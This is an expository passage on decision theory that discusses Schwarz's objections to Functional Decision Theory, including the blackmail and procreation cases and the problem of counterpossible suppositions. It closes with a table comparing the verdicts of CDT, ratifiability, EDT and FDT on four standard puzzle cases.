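In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain never to be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

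A defender of FDT can point out that the case has to be unusual. If ruin would cost you $100,000 and the blackmailer targets everyone she expects to pay, refusing is the better policy only if she mistakenly targets fewer than one in 100,000 of those who would refuse. At any higher error rate, FDT recommends paying too.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have existed, and he greatly values existing. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a causal agent would. Defenders can reply that the comparison is unfair because the causal agent benefits from a father who followed FDT. If fathers and sons always followed the same theory, few causal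 agents in this position would have been born, though those who were would still have happier lives.

This is part of a wider disagreement about how to measure success. Among people who are already being blackmailed, or who can already see the million, those who follow CDT do better. FDT does better only if we also count how an agent's way of deciding affects which situations it faces. Schwarz accepts that this can matter, but points out that someone might punish agents for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a problem as unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for how they decide. They think Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what it expects the agent to do, and any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

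Schwarz also suggests that a causal agent could get some of FDT's benefits by having different motives. An agent who cares about the other prisoner will stay silent, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that almost never arise.

Schwarz's most serious objection is that FDT's calculation requires an agent who is certain that it follows FDT to suppose that FDT's function gives an output it doesn't give. That supposition is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general method for handling such suppositions. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is at least possible. Until someone supplies a method,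 FDT's advice is clear only in simple cases, where people can agree on what would depend on the decision.

### Verdicts on four cases

An asterisk in the table below marks a verdict that depends on a disputed assumption. EDT's verdicts in the first three rows assume that nothing the agent knows beforehand screens off its choice from the lesion or the forecast. In Murder Lesion, defenders of ratifiability disagree about what Mary should do, since neither act is ratifiable. FDT's verdict in that case assumes that the lesion doesn't depend on her decision function. It is also unclear how much an updateless agent may learn from noticing that it is leaning towards shooting.

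In Newcomb Insurance, ratifiability's recommendation depends on whether the agent may settle on any equilibrium or only the best one. FDT's recommendation assumes that the predictor models the agent's reasoning rather than relying on a sign such as a gene. For the absent-minded driver, CDT needs thirding and EDT needs double halving. FDT needs neither, because the driver chooses one policy for both exits from the point of view he had in the bar.

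| | CDT | CDT with ratifiability | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke | Abstain* | Smoke |
| Murder Lesion | Shoot if the probability of shooting is below 0.3 | Neither act is ratifiable* | Don't shoot* | Shoot if the probability of the lesion is below 0.25* |
| Newcomb Insurance | Take one box if the predictor probably expected that, otherwise both; then bet "right" | Take one box or both, or only one if the best equilibrium is required; then bet "right"* | Take one box, bet "right"* | Take one box, bet "right"* |
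| Absent-minded driver | Drive on with probability 2/3* | Drive on with probability 2/3* | Drive on with probability 2/3* | Drive on with probability 2/3 |
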